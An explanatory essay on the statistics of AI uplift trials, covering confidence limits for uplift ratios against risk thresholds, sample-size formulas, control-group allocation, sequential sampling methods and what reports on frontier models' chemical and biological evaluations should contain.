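A developer needs an upper confidence limit below the threshold to say that uplift is below it, and a lower limit above the threshold to say that uplift is above it. Otherwise, the study hasn't settled the question. The required samples are large. Suppose the threshold is 2.8, the highest ratio that Anthropic considered acceptable for Claude Opus 4, and the true ratio is 2. With pass/fail outcomes, showing that the ratio is below the threshold takes about 710 people per group if the baseline success rate is 10%, and about 220 if it is 25%.

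### Why an estimate below the threshold isn't enough

If the true ratio is exactly at a threshold of 2.8, the estimate falls below the threshold about half the time, however large the study. In a small study, the estimate can fall below the threshold even when the true ratio is far above it. For example, true success rates of 60% and 15% give a true ratio of 4, but with 20 attempts per side the estimate is below 2.8 in 23% of repeats.

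The usual remedy is a one-sided 95% limit. The upper limit, calculated on the log scale, is the estimate multiplied by e^(1.645 × SE), where SE is the standard error of log R. It is also the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval. In the trial of Claude Opus 4, the observed ratio was 2.53. For the upper limit to fall below 2.8, the observed ratio would have had to be about 2.0 if "±" meant a standard deviation, or about 1.7 if "±" meant a 95% half-width.

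*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and that uplift studies should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, such as a ratio of 5. With a baseline of 10%, a two-sided test for any uplift would need only about 50 people per group to reach that power, but a study of that size couldn't show that a ratio of 2 is below 2.8.

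For non-significant results, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend *equivalence tests*, which check whether the data rule out effects beyond bounds chosen in advance. The upper half of such a test checks whether the upper confidence limit is below the upper bound. The developer should have to show that the ratio is below the threshold of 2.8. A model exactly at the threshold then passes only about 5% of the time, even in a small study, provided the interval has the right coverage. A study that is too small will therefore usually be inconclusive rather than falsely reassuring.

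Their proposal for zero baselines is less convincing. They treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people a new capability, and therefore call for the highest level of scrutiny. But a control group of 20 people with a true success rate of 5% has no successes 36% of the time, so an infinite observed ratio is weak evidence that people couldn't do the task before.

### How many participants a threshold claim needs

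Let T be the threshold and R the true ratio. The upper limit is below T if the estimate of log R is at least 1.645 standard errors below log T. For this to happen in 80% of repeats, the true log R must be a further 0.842 standard errors lower, because 80% of normally distributed estimates fall below the mean plus 0.842 standard errors. So we need

log(T/R) = 2.487 × SE.

With n people per group, the first-order formula gives SE² = [(1 − p1)/p1 + (1 − p0)/p0]/n. Solving for n gives

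n = 6.18 × [(1 − p1)/p1 + (1 − p0)/p0]/[log(T/R)]².

For a baseline of 10% and a true ratio of 2, the success rates are 20% and 10%, so the first bracket is 4 + 9 = 13. The log of 2.8/2 is 0.336, which squares to 0.113, so n = 710. For a baseline of 25%, the first bracket is 1 + 3 = 4 and n = 219. The expected numbers of baseline successes are then 71 and 55, which is plenty for the variance formula. Using the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval instead would raise n from 710 to about 900 in the first case.

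The required sample size depends most on the distance between the true ratio and the threshold. *The Connection between the Averted Infections Ratio and the Rate Ratio*, a paper on trials of HIV-prevention drugs, finds that sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that distance on the log scale.

| True ratio | Per group, baseline 10% | Per group, baseline 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 35 |
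| 1.5 | 233 | 75 |
| 2 | 710 | 219 |
| 2.5 | 5,777 | 1,733 |

(The top row is only a rough guide, because it implies about 10 baseline successes.) A developer can therefore rule out a ratio of 2.8 with a fairly small trial if the model doesn't help at all, but if the true ratio is 2.5, no realistic human trial with pass/fail outcomes will rule out 2.8.

The required sample size also depends on the control group's success rate, which is unknown before the trial. Active Site planned for a control rate of 18.8% and observed 6.6%. To show that a ratio of 2 is below 2.8, a trial would need about 330 people per group at the planned rate but about 1,130 at the observed rate. If it recruited 330 per group and the true rate was 6.6%, its power would be 38% instead of 80%.

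### Why the control group should often be larger

Each group contributes (1 − p)/p divided by its size to the variance of log R. In the 10% example, the control group contributes 9/n0 and the assisted group only 4/n1, so moving some people from the assisted group to the control group reduces the total. The best split is

n0/n1 = √{[(1 − p0)/p0]/[(1 − p1)/p1]},

which is √(9/4) = 1.5 here. Whenever the model helps, this is greater than √R. *Using information from network meta-analyses to optimize the power and sample allocation* describes the same choice for medical trials, where researchers can either minimise the standard error for a fixed total or minimise the total for a desired power.

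With one model, the best split has 546 assisted participants and 819 controls, which reduces the total slightly, from 1,420 with equal groups to 1,365. The reduction is larger when models share a control group, because each extra control improves every comparison. With two models, equal groups of 710 require 2,130 people. The best split has 450 people with each model and 955 controls, which reduces the total to 1,855.

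The best split also depends on cost. If an assisted participant costs four times as much as a control, the best ratio of controls to assisted participants doubles. When the model works alone and the baseline is human, the baseline costs more per attempt, so the evaluator should run the model many more times than there are people. Even with unlimited model runs, the 10% example needs 492 people in the baseline group.

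### Stopping at a set number of successes

Inverse binomial sampling, described earlier, helps an evaluator who doesn't know the baseline rate. If the baseline and the model are each run until they reach s successes, the squared standard error of log R is at most about 2/s, whatever the success rates. Showing that a ratio of 2 is below 2.8 requires 2/s to be about 0.018, so 110 successes per side are enough. With a baseline rate of 10%, this takes an average of 1,100 baseline runs and 550 model runs. With a baseline rate of 1%, it takes ten times as many runs.

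In the 2025 paper cited earlier, Mendo develops this idea into an estimator of the ratio with guaranteed accuracy. It has two sampling stages, with a calculation between them:

1. Each side runs until it has a few successes, at least three. The numbers of attempts give a first idea of the ratio.
2. The evaluator uses that estimate to choose two new targets, s1 successes for the model and s0 for the baseline. The targets must be high enough to guarantee the chosen accuracy, and they also keep the average numbers of runs on the two sides close to a chosen proportion.
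3. Each side runs again until it reaches its new target, which takes N1 and N0 attempts.

The estimate is

(s1 − 1)N0/[s0(N1 − 1)].

It is unbiased because (s1 − 1)/(N1 − 1) averages exactly p1 and N0/s0 averages exactly 1/p0. The guarantee is that the average squared error, divided by R², is below a chosen value A for every possible pair of success rates. For a typical error of 20%, A is 0.2² = 0.04. The targets then have to satisfy

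1/(s1 − 2) + 1/s0 + 1/[(s1 − 2)s0] ≤ 0.04,

which 53 model successes and 51 baseline successes do. With true rates of 20% and 10% and equal average numbers of runs, the whole procedure takes fewer than 495 runs per side on average.

A newer method needs fewer runs when success is rare. *Efficient estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms* (Mendo, 2026) gives a version in which a coin toss decides whether to use a model run or a baseline run. If the run fails, the evaluator tosses the coin again, and if it succeeds, the evaluator records which side it came from. A recorded success comes from the model with probability p1/(p1 + p0), so the odds that it does are p1/p0, the ratio being estimated. The evaluator continues until the model has 27 recorded successes, then starts a new count and continues until the baseline has 25. For the same rates and the same 20% error, this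 takes fewer than 400 runs per side on average. The main restriction is that runs must come in pairs, one from each side.

Neither method guarantees the coverage of a confidence interval, which a threshold claim needs. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, could give a limit from the guaranteed error alone, but with A = 0.04 the upper limit would be nearly eight times the estimate. Lowering the limit to 2.8 for an estimate of 2 would take about 3,500 pairs of runs. Approximate intervals are much narrower, and *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) cites several for ratios estimated this way. For a single success rate, *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2008) gives intervals with a guaranteed confidence level whatever the true rate. Combining two such intervals at 97.5%,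 one for each rate, would give a guaranteed 95% interval for the ratio, though a wide one.

These methods suit cheap automated runs much better than human trials. At the success rate of Active Site's control group, a study would need about 1,670 controls to reach 110 successes, and each control would need up to eight weeks in a laboratory.

Even when runs are automated, they must be independent, so a claim about a whole class of tasks needs a new randomly chosen task for each run. The evaluator must also fix the stopping rule beforehand, because stopping when the ratio happens to look low would bias the result.

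### What the report should contain

Readers should be able to recompute the ratio and its limits from the report. For the 10% example, this would be enough: "142 of 710 assisted participants and 71 of 710 controls succeeded, with one attempt each. The ratio is 2.0, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 2.50 (log method). The difference is 10 percentage points."

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for some of this information. Its first version has 28 criteria, written for benchmark tests.

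| What readers need | What the standard asks for |
|---|---|
| Successes and group sizes, or means, standard deviations and group sizes | Summary scores and the numbers of questions, runs and human participants, but not counts of successes |
| The meaning of every "±" | An uncertainty measure for the model, with the confidence level if it is an interval, and for full credit also one for the human baseline |
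| Which people, questions or controls are shared | Nothing specific |
| The method behind the interval | Nothing specific |
| The absolute difference beside the ratio | Both scores, from which readers can compute the difference |
| The threshold, and when it was set | Both, for full credit |

The standard's examples show why the missing items matter. In one, a fictional model scores 47.3%, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. In another, 15 human experts score 62%, with an interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. If the two scores are independent, the ratio is 0.76, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.93 computed on the log scale. But the scores may be correlated, because the model and the experts took the same test. The model's interval is based on 10 runs of the full test, and it's unclear from the example whether it also allows for the choice of questions. A reader therefore can't tell whether the ratio's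 interval is too wide or too narrow.

Miller recommends reporting the numbers of questions and clusters and, for comparisons, the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores. A reader could combine these with the two separate scores to compute an interval for the ratio. When each side answers every question once, it is better to report how many questions both sides got right, only the first did, only the second did, and neither did, because these four counts give the standard error directly.

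Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard. For one virology test, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 gave human baselines but no confidence intervals. So a reader couldn't calculate the error in the ratio of model to human scores from any one of these reports.

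*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that the standard's criteria do not cover human uplift trials. Those are the studies that most often report a ratio. An appendix to the standard gives preliminary advice on recruitment, training and statistical power, and refers evaluators to medical guidelines such as CONSORT. CONSORT is a good place to start because it recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects for yes/no outcomes.

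### When a large trial costs too much

One objection is that nobody will run trials this large. Active Site's trial had 153 participants, about a ninth of the 1,420 needed in the 10% example. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that laboratory uplift studies will usually be too small to have meaningful statistical power. Vaccaro and colleagues add that such studies can take months, while models improve from week to week.

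Graded outcomes are the most effective way to reduce the sample. The same formula applies to mean scores if we replace each (1 − p)/p with the squared standard deviation of individual scores divided by the squared mean. For example, if the mean scores are 50% and 25%, showing that the ratio of 2 is below 2.8 takes about 19 people per group with a standard deviation of 13 points, or 44 with 20 points, compared with 219 for pass/fail outcomes. These are the two more plausible standard deviations in the Claude Opus 4 trial. But if Opus 4's true ratio was the observed 2.53, showing that it was below 2.8 would have taken about 188 or 445 people per group, respectively.

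A developer can't use a ratio of scores as a multiplier for the probability of success in a risk model, because a plan that earns twice as many points isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

Pooling several small trials, as in Active Site's Bayesian model, also helps, but only to the extent that their effects are similar. Five trials with 142 people per group have as many participants as one trial with 710 per group, but if the true log ratio varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.2, the power to show that the average ratio is below 2.8 drops from 80% to about 67%. Reusing control participants from earlier trials saves money, but an old control group becomes a worse guide to what people can do now as more AI-written material appears on the internet.

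Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a threshold. That would be fast, but fitting the prediction requires past uplift ratios, which are few and noisy.

Another option is to set the threshold as a difference. In the 10% example, a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to an assisted rate of 28%, which is 18 points above the baseline. Showing that a true difference of 10 points is below 18 takes about 242 people per group instead of 710. The ratio needs more people because the assisted rate is compared with 2.8 times the measured baseline, which multiplies any error in the baseline by 2.8.

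Medical researchers face this choice in *non-inferiority trials*, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an old one by no more than a set margin. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* gives an example in which ruling out a doubling of risk takes 832 people per group, compared with 400 for a margin set as a difference. The formula above also gives 832 for a risk of 5% in both groups, 90% power and a one-sided 97.5% limit. *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials* (Li, Quartagno and colleagues, 2021) also finds that the choice of scale strongly affects the required sample size.

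But the ratio and difference thresholds agree only at the expected baseline rate, as *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* shows. If the baseline turned out to be 3% instead of 10%, a ratio of 2.8 would allow an assisted rate of 8.4%, while a difference of 18 points would allow 21%. A developer who is comfortable with 8.4% but not 21% should keep the ratio and accept the larger sample. In either case, the developer should choose the threshold before seeing the data.

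Amazon measured improvement as a difference rather than a ratio in the largest of these studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports 527 usable participants across four subject areas. Some participants wrote a plan with the model, while others wrote one without it and then used the model to revise it. Experts graded each plan. To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range, both for new plans and for revised ones. Improvements met this standard in one of the four areas.

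The other three results don't show that uplift was below 10% of the scale. The rule requires demonstrated uplift, so a noisy study can fail to meet it even when the true uplift is large. Gupta and colleagues also used a stricter significance test to allow for multiple comparisons, a practice that Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks. To rule out an improvement of 10 points on a 100-point scale, the upper confidence limit of the difference must be below 10. In one subject area, 45 people planned with the model from the start and 92 planned without it. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the observed difference would have to be below about 4 points.

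If none of these options is affordable, a developer can run a small trial and treat an inconclusive result as a reason for stricter safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. If the developer expects the true ratio to be well below the threshold, the cost of those safeguards is a reason to pay for a larger trial.
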